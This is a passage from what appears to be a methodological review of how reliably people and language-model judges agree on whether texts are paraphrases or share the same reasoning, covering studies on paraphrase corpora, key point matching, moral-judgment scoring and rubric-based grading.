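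An extra detail usually matters little in a news sentence, but in an explanation it may be the reason for the decision. Suppose two explanations attribute a loan rejection to the applicant's debts, and one also mentions the applicant's neighbourhood. A judge following the Microsoft instructions could reasonably call them equivalent.

### What happened when the instructions became more concrete

Dolan and Brockett tried several ways of making the task more precise, and agreement fell each time. A checkbox for marking that one sentence fully entailed the other also frustrated the raters and slowed them down. When they listed grammatical changes that should not count against equivalence, agreement fell sharply in most cases. Even after hundreds of judgments, the raters could suggest few general rules that would help.

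There is little evidence that people judge meaning best when left to their intuition. Dolan and Brockett give no figures for these trials. The checkbox also changed the task by adding a second, stricter question, whose standard most pairs did not clearly meet. It also gave raters more possible answers, and so more ways to disagree.

Higher agreement under the vague question does not show that the labels were better, since raters may only have shared a rough impression. A stricter question can expose differences in judgment that the vague one hid. To find out which question produced better labels, researchers would need to give raters the same pairs under both sets of instructions and check their answers on pairs with a known difference.

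Some firm rules helped. For example, Dolan and Brockett told raters to treat a name and a phrase referring back to it as equivalent, so "SCC" in one sentence matched "the company" in the other. This settled one recurring question, and raters used their own judgment for the rest.

In *Constructing Corpora for the Development and Evaluation of Paraphrase Systems*, Cohn, Callison-Burch and Lapata (2008) asked two linguistics graduates to mark which words in one sentence of a pair corresponded to which words in the other. They gave the graduates many written rules of this kind, covering names, tenses, pronouns and other common difficulties. Cohn and colleagues report high agreement. But the sentences in every pair were already supposed to express the same content, so the graduates never had to decide whether a pair matched. The graduates also corrected an alignment made by software, which probably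 made their answers more alike.

Even then, the two annotators sometimes divided the same match differently. One linked "aspects in detail" to "specific issues" as a block, while the other linked "aspects" to "issues" and "in detail" to "specific". Anyone matching the steps of two explanations will face the same problem.

These results suggest that a rule helps raters agree when it settles a specific question that keeps coming up. They give little reason to expect the same of a longer or stricter definition.

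### Two kappas for one Finnish corpus

Kanerva and colleagues gave their annotators far more guidance than the Microsoft raters had. The team wrote a 17-page manual, kept revising it, and met daily to discuss hard cases. Their corpus has 53,572 pairs, mostly from alternative Finnish subtitles for the same films and television episodes.

In place of a yes-or-no question, the annotators used a four-point scale:

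- **4:** a paraphrase in any reasonable context
- **3:** a paraphrase in this context
- **2:** related, but not a paraphrase
- **1:** unrelated

Annotators could also add flags to a score of 4 if one text was more detailed, the tone differed, or the texts had a small difference such as "this" for "that".

Most pairs have a label from only one annotator, but 1,175 have labels from two or more. Both the kappa of 0.62 against the team's consensus and the kappa of 0.41 between annotators come from these pairs. The 0.62 equals the Microsoft figure, but the 0.41 is the fairer comparison because the Microsoft figure also measures agreement between independent judges.

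Comparing annotators with a consensus built from their own labels can raise agreement substantially. For example, if two annotators choose the same label for half the pairs and the team sides with one of them on each of the others, each annotator will match the consensus on 75% of the pairs on average. In the study's data, individual labels matched the consensus 68.7% of the time. Based on the two kappas, two annotators probably chose the same full label for only about half the pairs.

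The fine distinctions explain little of this disagreement. When Kanerva and colleagues ignored the flags for tone and small deviations, the kappa between annotators rose only from 0.41 to 0.45. But nearly all the pairs in the corpus are paraphrases of some sort, so most disagreements were about the kind or degree of paraphrase. The low kappa is therefore weak evidence about how well the annotators would notice that two texts mean different things.

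### Different questions about the same pairs

Corpora are difficult to compare because they differ in their sentences, raters and questions all at once. Kovatchev (2022), in *Paraphrasing, Textual Entailment, and Semantic Similarity Above Word Level*, avoids this problem. He, Darina Gold and Torsten Zesch asked crowdworkers several questions about the same 520 pairs of sentences on education, technology and language. Ten workers answered each question about each pair. The researchers ran the questions as separate tasks so that workers would not infer one answer from another.

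| Question | Average agreement | Average kappa with the majority |
|---|---|---|
| Do the sentences contradict each other? | 94% | 0.71 |
| Do they have approximately the same meaning? | 87% | 0.67 |
| Does the first make the second true? | 83% | 0.61 |
| Is the first more specific than the second? | 80% | 0.56 |

Workers also rated the similarity of each pair from 0 to 5. Their ratings had an average correlation of 0.69 with the mean rating for each pair, and the standard deviation of the ratings for a pair averaged 1.05 points.

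As with the Finnish consensus, these kappas partly compare workers with their own votes, but their order still indicates that workers found it easier to judge whether two sentences had the same meaning than whether one followed from the other. That fits the trouble the Microsoft raters had with the entailment checkbox.

The strict definition of paraphrase requires each sentence to entail the other, but only 64% of the pairs that most workers called paraphrases also had entailment in both directions by majority vote. Another 28% had it in one direction, and 8% in neither. By contrast, 94% of the pairs with entailment in both directions also counted as paraphrases. The cut-offs may explain some of the missing entailments, since each relation needed six votes out of ten, and a pair could narrowly pass on one question and narrowly fail on another. But the pattern matches the Microsoft corpus,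 where raters also accepted pairs in which one sentence contained more information than the other.

To check whether an explanation omits a consideration, it is therefore better to ask separately whether each text entails the other than to ask whether the two mean the same, although annotators agree slightly less about entailment.

### How context creates two readings

All these pairs can be judged more or less on their own, but in conversation, meaning depends more on the situation. Wegmann, van den Broek and Nguyen (2024), in *What's Mine becomes Yours*, studied paraphrase in 600 exchanges from NPR and CNN interviews. Raters decided whether the host had paraphrased any part of what the guest had just said and, if so, highlighted the matching words.

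Context can make two phrases equivalent that otherwise are not. One guest mentioned that he was about to commentate on a papal mass for the 20th time, and the host replied that the guest had been doing this for a while. Context can also show that two phrases with the same referent are not part of a paraphrase. One guest said that militants were firing on "the military", and the host asked why "the army" had decided to move in that day. Both phrases referred to the same thing, but the host was asking a new question.

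Wegmann and colleagues trained the raters for about 15 minutes with worked examples. A rater had to answer each example correctly before seeing the next, and 49% of those who finished the training passed. Those who passed made 5,581 judgments, up to 21 per exchange. In the table, agreement with the majority is how often a rater's answer matched the majority answer of the other raters.

| Set | Exchanges | Paraphrases by majority vote | Average raters per exchange | Agreement with the majority | Alpha |
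|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 100 | 54 | 20.1 | 71% | 0.32 |
| Random | 100 | 13 | 5.7 | 72% | 0.23 |
| Rich in paraphrases | 400 | 254 | 7.5 | 65% | 0.19 |

Two features of the design help to explain the lowest alpha values. Paraphrases are scarce in the random set, which lowers alpha even if raters are equally accurate. In the random and paraphrase-rich sets, the researchers also collected extra judgments on exchanges that divided the first raters. Items with more labels count more towards alpha, so these disputed exchanges lowered it. Alpha was still only 0.32 in the balanced set, where neither feature applies.

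One exchange in the balanced set split the raters almost evenly. The guest said that maybe the money would help, and the host replied, "It can't hurt, let's put it that way." Nine of 20 raters called this a paraphrase. They could have read "it can't hurt" as a cautious way of saying that the money will do some good, which repeats the guest's point. The other 11 could have read it literally, as saying only that the money would do no harm, in which case the host was politely declining to agree.

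The words fit both interpretations, so reading them more carefully will not show which is right. The host's tone of voice might, but the raters had only a transcript. Written explanations can be ambiguous in the same way. If a loan assessment contains the words "has some savings", one reader may take them as a point in the applicant's favour, while another may take them as a hint that the savings are too small.

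The raters agreed fairly well about where a paraphrase was, but less about whether two passages were close enough to count as one. When at least two raters saw a paraphrase in an exchange, on average at least half of the words they highlighted were the same.

### Whether finer categories help

Some researchers think it is a mistake to judge only whether two texts are paraphrases, yes or no. They divide paraphrases into types according to what changed, such as a word replaced by a synonym, a new word order, or an adjective turned into a verb. Wahle (2025), in *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection*, argues that a yes-or-no label doesn't show which changes preserved the meaning. He found that language models trained on paraphrase types improved at related tasks such as detecting plagiarism.

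Paraphrase types also help find a system's weaknesses. Kovatchev compared two automatic systems that each judged 76% of all pairs correctly. On pairs where one sentence leaves out words that the reader must supply, one system scored 64% and the other 74%.

Paraphrase types have not made human raters agree more. Meier, Wahle and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Human Understanding of Paraphrase Types in Large Language Models*, trained 15 students and gave them all the same five test examples. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two raters), was 0.92 on whether the meaning was the same, 0.68 on whether a language model had correctly applied the requested type of change, and 0.61 on why an attempt had failed. The researchers wrote the five examples themselves to test attention, so the 0.92 is weak evidence of how well raters would agree on difficult pairs.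 But the drop to 0.61 occurred with the same examples and the same raters.

Agreement also depends on the type of paraphrase. In *Say It Another Way* (2025), two annotators checked paraphrases written by language models. Their agreement was moderate to strong for changed prepositions and for a more formal style, but low for synonyms and for switches between active and passive voice. The paper suggests that the first two types have clearer criteria, but this cannot be the whole explanation, because the difference between active and passive voice is also well defined.

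*How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) used a simpler division, asking two validators to judge whether a model's paraphrase kept the meaning and, separately, whether it sounded natural. The worked examples included a fluent sentence with the opposite meaning and a clumsy one with the right meaning. The number of paraphrases that only one validator objected to was 0 out of 100 in English, 11 in Russian and 23 in Serbian. These are raw counts, and validators who approve nearly everything will rarely disagree. Still, disagreement varied widely between languages under the same instructions, perhaps because the model wrote worse Serbian.

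Finer categories show where raters disagree but don't remove the disagreement. They also describe how the wording changed, which is of limited use for comparing explanations. For example, replacing "debts" with either "liabilities" or "neighbourhood" swaps one noun for another, but only "neighbourhood" changes the reason.

### Error, ambiguity and personal standards

Low agreement has at least three possible causes. A rater may have misread the pair, the pair may have two reasonable readings, or the raters may read it the same way but disagree about how similar two texts must be to count as paraphrases. Kappa and alpha do not distinguish these causes. The best evidence for separating them comes from entailment studies, in which several people label the same sentence pairs by whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither.

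*In the Eye of the Beholder* notes widespread variation among the labels in ChaosNLI, a dataset with many annotators per item. If most disagreements were careless mistakes, a large majority of an item's annotators should have chosen the same label, with only a few stray votes.

The VariErr dataset tests for mistakes more directly. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes how four annotators labelled 500 pairs and explained each label, producing 1,933 explanations. They then judged whether each label and its explanation were valid together, which gave 7,732 further judgments, four for every explanation. A label is probably a mistake if its explanation is judged invalid, but if two conflicting labels are both judged valid, the pair probably has two reasonable answers.

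In one VariErr item, annotators judged whether "yeah i can believe that" entails "I agree with what you said". Two said it does, and two said the first statement neither entails nor contradicts the second. Both answers are defensible, since people say "I can believe that" either to agree or only to grant that something is plausible.

Wegmann and colleagues' interview data allow a rough estimate of how much disagreement comes from mistakes. They inspected 100 judgments from the random set and found 90 at least plausible. Raters in that set disagreed with the majority about 28% of the time. Even if every implausible judgment was one of those disagreements, mistakes would account for only about a third of them. The sample is small, though, and "plausible" is a lenient standard, because a sympathetic reader can find a justification for most labels. Mistakes can also come from researchers, not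 just careless crowdworkers. In an early pilot, the lead author labelled the same exchanges twice, a week apart, and sometimes gave different answers.

Differences in personal standards may be as important as ambiguity. In a dataset released by Leonardelli and colleagues, the same four people rated 500 pairs of Quora questions from −5 to 5 for how close they were to being paraphrases. For "Have you seen an alien craft?" and "Have you ever seen an alien?", the ratings were −1, −3, 5 and 4. The difference between a spacecraft and its pilot is obvious, so the raters probably disagreed about how much it mattered.

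Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, found that differences between annotators were systematic. One of the four annotators gave low scores to 59.2% of the Quora question pairs, while another gave high scores to 79.2%, so these two must have given opposite verdicts on at least 38% of the pairs. It seems unlikely that so many short questions are ambiguous.

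The same was true of the four VariErr annotators, whose pairwise kappas ranged from 0.31 to 0.41. One chose "neither" most often, and another chose "contradicts" most often. Chen and colleagues trained a classifier to predict which of the four had written a given label and explanation. It was right 56.5% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. When it used the average of 50 responses from one annotator, accuracy rose to 96.4%. Part of this accuracy reflects writing habits, such as explanation length, but random mistakes would not produce such a consistent pattern. Consistency does not prove that an annotator's standard is legitimate, however, because someone who has misunderstood the instructions can also be consistent.

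Each cause needs a different remedy. Adding raters cancels out random mistakes. When raters apply different standards, they need an agreed rule about which details matter, which depends on the purpose of the comparison. If a pair is truly ambiguous, neither remedy will produce a single right answer, and the most accurate record is the split in the votes. A dataset that keeps only the majority label will record the exchange about the money as "not a paraphrase", with no sign that the vote was 11 to 9.

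## Annotation studies of shared reasons

Two texts can differ in meaning and still give the same reason. Suppose someone has to say whether a girl is two years old. After reading a caption, they write that it doesn't mention her age. After seeing the photo, they write that it is hard to tell how old she is. These sentences aren't paraphrases, but both give the same reason, that the evidence doesn't establish her age.

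*In the Eye of the Beholder* contains the most direct test of whether people can judge that two explanations express the same reasoning. The researchers used 225 statements, each paired with a photo and its caption. Five people labelled every statement true, false or neither, first from the caption and later from the photo, and explained each label. The researchers told them that one short sentence was enough for an explanation.

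The same person had explained both judgments, so the researchers could check whether that person's reason had changed. They checked 850 pairs of explanations, one pair per person for each of the 170 statements on which the five people's pattern of disagreement differed between caption and photo.

| | Same reason | Different reason |
|---|---|---|
| **Same label** | 234 | 157 |
| **Different label** | 14 | 414 |

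The other 31 pairs are presumably those the researchers marked as unclear because an explanation was too brief or generic to compare.

In one of the 157 pairs in the top right cell, the annotator called a statement about a girl false both times. The annotator's reason when judging from the caption was that the girl was playing, not learning a new program, and when judging from the photo, that her parents weren't in it.

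People who changed their label nearly always changed their reason, and people who kept their label still changed their reason in 40% of the pairs that the researchers could classify. That rate is probably not typical of explanations in general, because the researchers chose statements on which the votes had shifted, and because a photo offers different evidence from a caption.

One of the paper's authors classified all 850 pairs, and a second independently classified 101 of them. They agreed on 89.1% of those 101, with a kappa of 0.74. Agreement of 89.1% would give about that kappa if both authors judged only whether the reason was the same or different, and each chose "different" about 70% of the time, as in the full set.

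The labels may have made the task easier. When the label changed, the reason had almost always changed too, so a rater could get those pairs right without reading closely. The two authors disagreed on 11 of the 101 pairs. If the sample resembled the full set, about 48 of its pairs kept the same label. In the worst case, all 11 disagreements were among those 48, and the authors would have agreed on only 77% of them, with a kappa of about 0.5. Same-label pairs are also the ones where comparing reasons is most necessary.

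Other features of the design also made agreement more likely. The explanations were very short, and one person wrote both halves of each pair, so differences in writing style were small. The two raters were also collaborators on the paper.

### Making the same point for different reasons

Explanations often list several pieces of evidence, and two writers can notice the same thing but disagree about why it matters. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, separated agreement about what was noticed from agreement about why it mattered. They asked language models whether a person or an AI had come up with a text's ideas, and which had written its prose. For each piece of evidence, a model named a feature of the text, quoted an example, labelled the feature as pointing to a human or an AI, and gave a reason.

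One of the texts was a poem about a butterfly whose beauty makes it lonely. The model Claude Opus 5.5 noted that the poem reverses the usual story of a caterpillar's transformation, and took this as a sign of a human author because the reversal seemed naive and personal. Another model might draw the same conclusion from the reversal for a different reason, namely that AI-written poems rarely break with convention.

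Desai and colleagues used Opus 5.5 as a judge to compare explanations of 2,854 texts in two steps:

1. The judge saw the features and quotations but not what each model had concluded from them. It grouped items from the two explanations that made the same point.
2. It then saw what each model had concluded from the features and why, and decided whether the items in each group rested on the same reason.

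By this measure, models often reached the same verdict in different ways. Any two of the three models compared agreed on 96% to 98% of verdicts, but they interpreted shared evidence the same way in only 63% to 76% of groups when judging ideas, and 84% to 88% when judging prose. They agreed even less on which evidence was decisive. Their lists of decisive points had an overlap of 0.54 to 0.68, where 1 means identical lists.

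These figures depend on the judge's accuracy, so Desai and colleagues had two annotators check its judgments, one on 32 texts and the other on 24. The annotators said whether the items in each group made the same point, whether they gave the same reason, and whether the leftover items had no match. The table shows how much the annotators agreed with each other and with the judge, measured by Gwet's AC1, another agreement statistic that corrects for chance.

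| Question | Annotators with each other | Judge with annotator 1 | Judge with annotator 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas: same point? | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Ideas: same reason? | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| Ideas: no match for leftover items? | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.82 |
| Prose: same point? | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| Prose: same reason? | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.87 |
| Prose: no match for leftover items? | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.85 |

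"Same reason" scored lower than "same point" in all six comparisons. The annotators' gap for prose could be due to chance in a sample of this size, and it nearly disappears (0.92 for points and 0.91 for reasons) on a second measure that ignores items both annotators rejected. The gap for ideas is larger and appears on both measures.

These scores can't be compared directly with the kappa of 0.74 for captions and photos. AC1 has the same formula as kappa but estimates chance agreement as 2π(1 − π), where π is the raters' average share of yes answers, so unlike kappa it stays close to raw agreement when nearly every answer is yes. An AC1 of 0.83 corresponds to a kappa of 0.77 if both annotators say yes to 70% of groups, but only 0.23 if both say yes to 90%.

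The annotation procedure probably raised agreement too. The annotators checked groups that the judge had already proposed, so they didn't have to find the shared points themselves. The researchers also counted "partly" answers as no and dropped "unsure" answers, which removed some of the hardest cases. "Partly" may often be the most accurate answer about two reasons, as it was for the two proofs that 91 is not prime.

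The annotators agreed least about the leftover items, where they had to look for matches that the judge might have missed. On this question, and on whether items made the same point, each annotator agreed more with the judge than with the other annotator. The judge may have been right more often than either of them, or seeing its answers first may have influenced both annotators. To find out, researchers would need to have people match the items before seeing the judge's groups.

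The judge did about as well as a person at deciding whether two items gave the same reason. It agreed with one annotator slightly less than the two annotators agreed with each other, and with the other annotator slightly more. This result covers only one judge and a few dozen texts.

### Matching arguments to key points

The largest set of judgments about shared reasons comes from attempts to summarise public debates. Bar-Haim, Eden and colleagues (2020), in *From Arguments to Key Points*, started with 7,000 short arguments that members of the public had written about 28 controversial topics, such as whether to ban homeschooling. A professional debater who had not seen the arguments wrote up to seven key points for each side of each topic, for example "Parents are not qualified as teachers." For each argument, raters then marked every key point that fitted, or "None" if none did. If two arguments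 match the same key point, they share a reason, at least broadly.

Eight raters judged each argument. All had done well on earlier tasks for the same team, but the researchers still removed some for being wrong more than 10% of the time about which side an argument took, or for having an average kappa below 0.3 with the other raters.

The raters identified each argument's side correctly 98% of the time, so they had probably understood the arguments well enough. But they agreed only moderately on which key points the arguments matched, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.44.

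Removing raters who often disagree with the rest raises agreement almost by definition. It excludes careless raters, but also careful ones who consistently apply a different standard. The earlier evidence on paraphrase suggests that careful raters of this kind are common.

The researchers then pooled the votes, counting a key point as a match if at least 60% of raters had chosen it.

| Result of the vote | Share of arguments |
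|---|---|
| One key point | 67.5% |
| More than one key point | 5.0% |
| No key point | 4.7% |
| No clear result | 22.8% |

One argument with no clear result was that homeschooling lets parents with fringe views impose them on children who never hear alternatives. Between 40% and 60% of raters matched it to each of two key points, that parents are not qualified as teachers and that nobody can regulate homeschools. Both matches are reasonable because the argument is about what bad parents might teach and the lack of anyone to stop them.

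Bar-Haim and colleagues dropped a pair of argument and key point from the final dataset if more than 15% but fewer than 60% of raters had called it a match. Another professional debater then matched 100 of the arguments to key points, and agreed with the dataset's labels with a kappa of 0.82.

The same data gave a kappa of 0.44 between individual raters and 0.82 between an expert and the final labels. Pooling eight opinions improved the labels by cancelling out some mistakes. But the researchers had also removed the pairs that divided the raters, so the 0.82 doesn't measure how well an expert would do on those. Anyone who used the dataset to estimate how reliably people recognise shared reasons would get a figure that is much too high.

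### Whether a fresh panel would agree

A follow-up study, *Quantitative Argument Summarization and Beyond* (Bar-Haim, Kantor and colleagues, 2020), offers a better test of pooled labels. Raters saw one comment and one key point at a time and judged whether the key point captured the gist of the comment or was directly supported by something in it. Seven people judged each pair. Before any filtering, their Fleiss' kappa was 0.38, compared with 0.86 for which side a comment took.

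The researchers then had 14 people judge each of 300 pairs, randomly divided the judgments on each pair into two panels of seven, and took a majority vote in each. The two panels' verdicts agreed with a kappa of 0.63. The researchers again excluded raters who agreed poorly with others, but with a much lower cut-off of 0.1, and they do not report removing pairs with close votes.

A kappa of 0.63 is well above 0.38, but lower than it would be if the raters had only made random mistakes. Suppose half the pairs really matched, all pairs were equally difficult, and each rater was independently right 81% of the time. Two individual raters would then have a kappa of about 0.38. A majority of seven would be right 97% of the time, and two such panels would have a kappa of about 0.89. The comparison is rough, since the 0.38 and the 0.63 come from different sets of pairs. But the gap between 0.63 and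 0.89 suggests that much of the disagreement is concentrated in particular pairs that divide people however many of them vote.

### Whether a match means the same reasoning

Labels can be consistent without measuring shared reasoning. Shi and Cocarascu (2026), in *Key Point Analysis Needs Structure Recovery*, examined three topics from a later version of the key point dataset. They showed annotators a key point and all the arguments the dataset matched to it, and asked them to pick the arguments that expressed the key point's underlying reasoning. The annotators picked 68.3%. If that proportion is the same for every key point, two arguments chosen at random from those matched to the same key point would both express its reasoning only about 47% of the time.

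Part of the gap may come from the change of question. The original raters looked for key points they could associate with an argument, and an argument can support a key point without expressing the same reasoning. The share that annotators accepted ranged from 59% to 83% across topics, but because each topic had only one annotator, the effect of the topic can't be separated from that of the annotator.

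When a language model wrote the key points and grouped the arguments itself, the same annotators accepted 85.7% of its matches. This score falls only when an argument is put in a group where it doesn't belong, so a model can raise it by leaving out doubtful arguments.

Shi and Cocarascu also found errors in the opposite direction. On one topic, annotators reread the arguments that the dataset lists as matching no key point. They agreed for only 33.6% of these arguments and could match the rest to an existing key point.

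Overlap between key points may explain some of these missed matches. Annotators judged that only 52.5% of the key points expressed distinct ideas. In the list for mandatory child vaccination, for example, an annotator treated saving lives, protecting others and preventing the spread of disease as one idea. If an argument fits several nearly identical key points, raters' votes can split among them so that no key point reaches 60%. The dataset would then record no match, even though every rater had recognised the reason.

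The debater who wrote the key points determined how finely reasons were divided, and the raters had to use that division. A list with one key point about saving lives instead of four would have produced different matches and probably higher agreement.

### Sorting explanations by type of reasoning

Raters agree much more when they only have to say what type of reason an explanation gives. The LiTEx scheme sorts explanations of entailment judgments into eight categories. The first six in the table depend on the texts, and the last two depend on outside knowledge.

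| Category | What the explanation relies on |
|---|---|
| Coreference | Whether two expressions refer to the same thing |
| Syntactic | How the sentences are built |
| Semantic | What the words mean |
| Pragmatic | What a text implies without stating it |
| Absence of mention | Information that the text doesn't give |
| Logic conflict | Two claims that cannot both be true |
| Factual knowledge | A fact about the world |
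| Inferential knowledge | What is likely, given how the world usually works |

For *Agree, Disagree, Explain*, a trained student sorted more than 3,300 explanations from VariErr and a similar dataset, LiveNLI, into categories. A second trained student independently sorted 100 from each dataset. Their kappa was 0.79 for VariErr and 0.83 for LiveNLI. They agreed most reliably on the most common category, absence of mention, at about 90%. They agreed on only about 70% of the explanations that relied on factual knowledge, though the samples contained very few.

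These values are higher than the kappas for matching reasons, but the students had an easier task. They read one explanation at a time and compared it with written definitions, so they did not have to decide how much two explanations must have in common to count as the same.

The categories are also too broad to identify a reason. In one item, an author starts with hunches about what can go wrong in running an agency, and annotators judged the claim that the hunches were unrealistic. Two annotators said it was false, one because people who write about a topic usually know something about it, and the other because the author had given evidence. Both explanations count as inferential knowledge, even though they give different reasons.

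The opposite also happens. Another item gave a phone number for a man named Henry Wray, followed by a claim that people could reach him at a number with a different area code. Annotators rejected the claim because the numbers didn't match. Depending on how they put it, their explanations went into three different categories:

- **Logic conflict:** the two numbers do not match.
- **Semantic:** he can be reached at a different number.
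- **Inferential knowledge:** the second number probably won't reach him.

Most readers would say all three annotators had the same reason. So knowing whether two explanations share a category isn't enough to tell whether they share a reason.

Comparing categories would also be less reliable than assigning them. The two students agreed on the category of roughly 83% of explanations. If their disagreements are independent, they would agree on the categories of both explanations in a pair only about 69% of the time. For some of the remaining pairs, they would still agree on whether the two explanations shared a category, but partly by luck.

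Even when all four annotators chose the same label, 24% of explanation pairs in VariErr and 38% in LiveNLI belonged to different categories. Writing habits account for some of this. One LiveNLI annotator used inferential knowledge in 54% of explanations and another in 16%, although both judged mostly the same items. An annotator who usually writes about what is likely may have the same reason in mind as one who usually writes about what the words mean.

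### What raises agreement

The studies used different statistics and different material, so the figures in this table are not a ranking.

| Study | What raters decided | Raters | Choices | Agreement between individuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *In the Eye of the Beholder* | Whether one person's two explanations gave the same reason | Two authors | Same, different or unclear | Kappa 0.74 |
| Desai and colleagues | Whether items already grouped together gave the same reason | Two annotators | Yes, no, partly or unsure | AC1 0.83 for ideas, 0.80 for prose |
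| Bar-Haim and colleagues, original study | Which key points an argument matched | Eight crowdworkers per argument | Up to seven key points, or none | Kappa 0.44 |
| Bar-Haim and colleagues, follow-up | Whether a comment matched one key point | Seven crowdworkers per pair | Match, no match or unclear | Kappa 0.38 |
| *Agree, Disagree, Explain* | What type of reason an explanation gave | Two trained students | Eight categories | Kappa 0.79 and 0.83 |

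Filtering has a large effect on reported agreement. In the original key point study, agreement jumped to 0.82 after votes were pooled and divisive pairs were dropped. The follow-up pooled votes without dropping divisive pairs, and agreement was 0.63. Excluding raters and discarding unsure answers also raise agreement. These are reasonable ways to build a clean dataset, but they hide how often people disagree about an ordinary pair.

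Training probably also helps. The authors and the trained students agreed far more than the crowdworkers did, but their tasks were also different, and none of these studies gave the same pairs to trained and untrained raters under the same instructions.

The students chose among eight categories and agreed well, while crowdworkers who had essentially two choices did not, so definitions may matter more than the number of options. Each LiTEx category has a written definition with examples, whereas a rater judging whether a key point captures the "gist" of a comment must decide how close the match has to be. This fits the evidence on paraphrase, where a rule helped raters when it settled one specific recurring question.

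Short texts make the task easier because a single sentence usually contains one consideration, so a rater only has to decide whether it is the same as another. But text length can't explain the differences in the table, because nearly all the texts were short. The arguments in the key point study averaged fewer than 20 words, about as long as many of the one-sentence explanations.

An explanation several paragraphs long may contain ten considerations, some essential and others mentioned in passing. To judge whether two such explanations share their reasoning, a rater must find the considerations, match them and decide which are essential. Desai and colleagues spared their annotators most of this work by having the models list their evidence and the judge match it, but the annotators still agreed least about whether the judge had missed a match.

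## Scoring explanations against a reference answer

A scoring key makes long explanations easier to compare. It lists in advance the reasons or steps that matter, so scorers only have to decide whether a new explanation contains them. Psychologists, teachers and mathematicians all use such keys, so there is evidence on how much a key helps, and some on how good explanations are scored when the key's author didn't foresee them.

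### Matching moral reasons to a manual

The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg studied how people justify moral decisions, using a Moral Judgment Interview in which an interviewer describes a dilemma and asks open-ended questions about it. In the best-known dilemma, a man called Heinz cannot afford a drug that would save his dying wife, and the interviewee says whether he should steal it. The score depends on the reasons given, not the verdict. In an example from *Measuring Moral Judgment* (Elm and Weber, 1994), concern for the law counts as stage 2 of Kohlberg's six stages if the person worries about going to jail, and as stage 4 if the person wants to maintain social order.

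The scoring key is Colby and Kohlberg's manual, *The measurement of moral judgment* (1987). Scorers follow 17 steps. In the first six, they divide the interview into separate judgments. In the next eight, they match these to "criterion judgments", which are model reasons that the manual lists under each stage. In the last three, they use the matches to calculate a stage score for the person.

Trained scorers agree well. Elm and Weber describe the method's reliability as well within acceptable limits. In the brain-imaging study *Mode of Effective Connectivity within a Putative Neural Network Differentiates Moral Cognitions*, two blinded experts reached an interrater reliability of 0.88 on the standard interview.

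That agreement may not come from the manual, however. Dawson (2001), in *Layers of Structure*, had eight expert scorers think aloud as they scored up to 42 interview passages. Two had trained with Kohlberg. The other six ignored the topic of an argument and judged only how abstract its ideas were and how it connected them. The two groups' scores were within one full level 97.6% of the time and within half a level 71.4% of the time. The Kohlberg scorers had helped develop the manual and worked from its principles without opening it, so the study provides little evidence about how well an ordinary scorer would do with the manual in hand.

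The scorers also gave the same score for different reasons. In one passage, an interviewee said that education would make life richer because "your mind would be open to a lot more things". All eight placed the passage at the same level. One considered what a "richer life" and an "open mind" meant. Another noticed that the speaker saw education as adding to life, not transforming it. Others looked only at the form of the argument, in which one abstract idea leads to another. Annotators can also choose the same label for different reasons, but these scorers were experts whose job was to classify reasoning.

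### What the moral scores measure

Dawson's main objection is that the manual makes scorers match the content of an argument, although Kohlberg's theory is about its structure. No manual can list every idea people might raise about a dilemma, and a manual is least dependable for explanations unlike those used to write it. The criterion judgments came from interviews with a group of New England schoolboys, the youngest of whom were 10 when the study began, and Dawson thinks this left the lower stages poorly defined. When she and a colleague used the other system to rescore the manual's own entries for two dilemmas, they placed about a quarter of the entries for stages 1 and 2 a level higher than the manual did. In 637 interviews scored both ways, the systems agreed within half a level in 84% to 89% of cases at the upper levels, but only 50% to 61% at two lower levels.

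Rest, Narvaez and colleagues (1999), in *A Neo-Kohlbergian Approach*, doubt that interviews reveal people's moral reasoning. They cite psychological research in which people could report their conclusions but not how they reached them. They also point out that Kohlberg's interviewees sounded like the philosopher John Rawls, while those of his critic Carol Gilligan sounded like feminists. People's explanations may therefore also be unfaithful, and two scorers can agree perfectly about which listed reason a person gave even if that reason played no part in the decision.

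Rest and his colleagues had developed a competing test, in which people rate and rank ready-made reasons. People's reasoning is rated as more advanced on this test than in the interview, as Elm and Weber note, probably because recognising a good argument is easier than producing one. An interview score therefore depends partly on how well someone can put reasons into words.

Gilligan objected that the scheme penalises a legitimate kind of reasoning. As *The moral justification scale* (2000) summarises her argument, Kohlberg treated abstract principle as the highest form of moral judgment, so people who focus on how a decision affects relationships receive lower scores. Elm and Weber report that later studies generally supported using the theory for both sexes. But even if men and women had equal average scores, the scheme could still undervalue reasoning about relationships in both.

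### Marking students' explanations

In schools, the key is usually a rubric, which describes what an answer must contain to earn each mark. In *Towards Transparent AI Grading*, Iyer, Ravikiran and colleagues (2025) tested the language model GPT-4 on 2,750 short answers to ten questions in science, biology and English. Two people had already marked every answer. The model received the question, the rubric and any reading passage, and the researchers averaged its marks over several attempts.

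GPT-4's mark exactly matched the first grader's on 51.8% of answers and the second grader's on 53.8%. The two graders' marks differed by no more than a fifth of the scale on 1,575 answers, or 57%, which means they gave the same mark, since these questions are worth only two or three points.

These results don't show that GPT-4 was nearly as good as a person. The researchers deliberately included many answers on which the two graders disagreed, which lowered the agreement between the graders far below its normal rate. This lowered GPT-4's average match with the graders less, because the model could still match one of them on a disputed answer. The highest possible average was about 79%.

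Iyer and colleagues also asked whether GPT-4's justifications could show which answers people would disagree about. They had GPT-4 write six short justifications for each answer and grouped those that entailed each other. Variety in the justifications correlated only weakly with disagreement between the graders (0.17). For example, the graders agreed completely about an answer on koalas and pandas, but GPT-4 gave several different criticisms of it, including that it never mentioned pythons and that it described diets without contrasting them. GPT-4 also gave the same justification every time for an answer on stretching plastics that the graders had disagreed about.

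Tutoring systems use a reference answer during a conversation. AutoTutor, which Arthur Graesser and colleagues developed at the University of Memphis, has a list of points that a good answer to each question should include, and a list of common misconceptions. After each reply, the program compares what the student has said with each expected point. It counts the point as covered if the similarity is above a threshold, and otherwise gives a hint.

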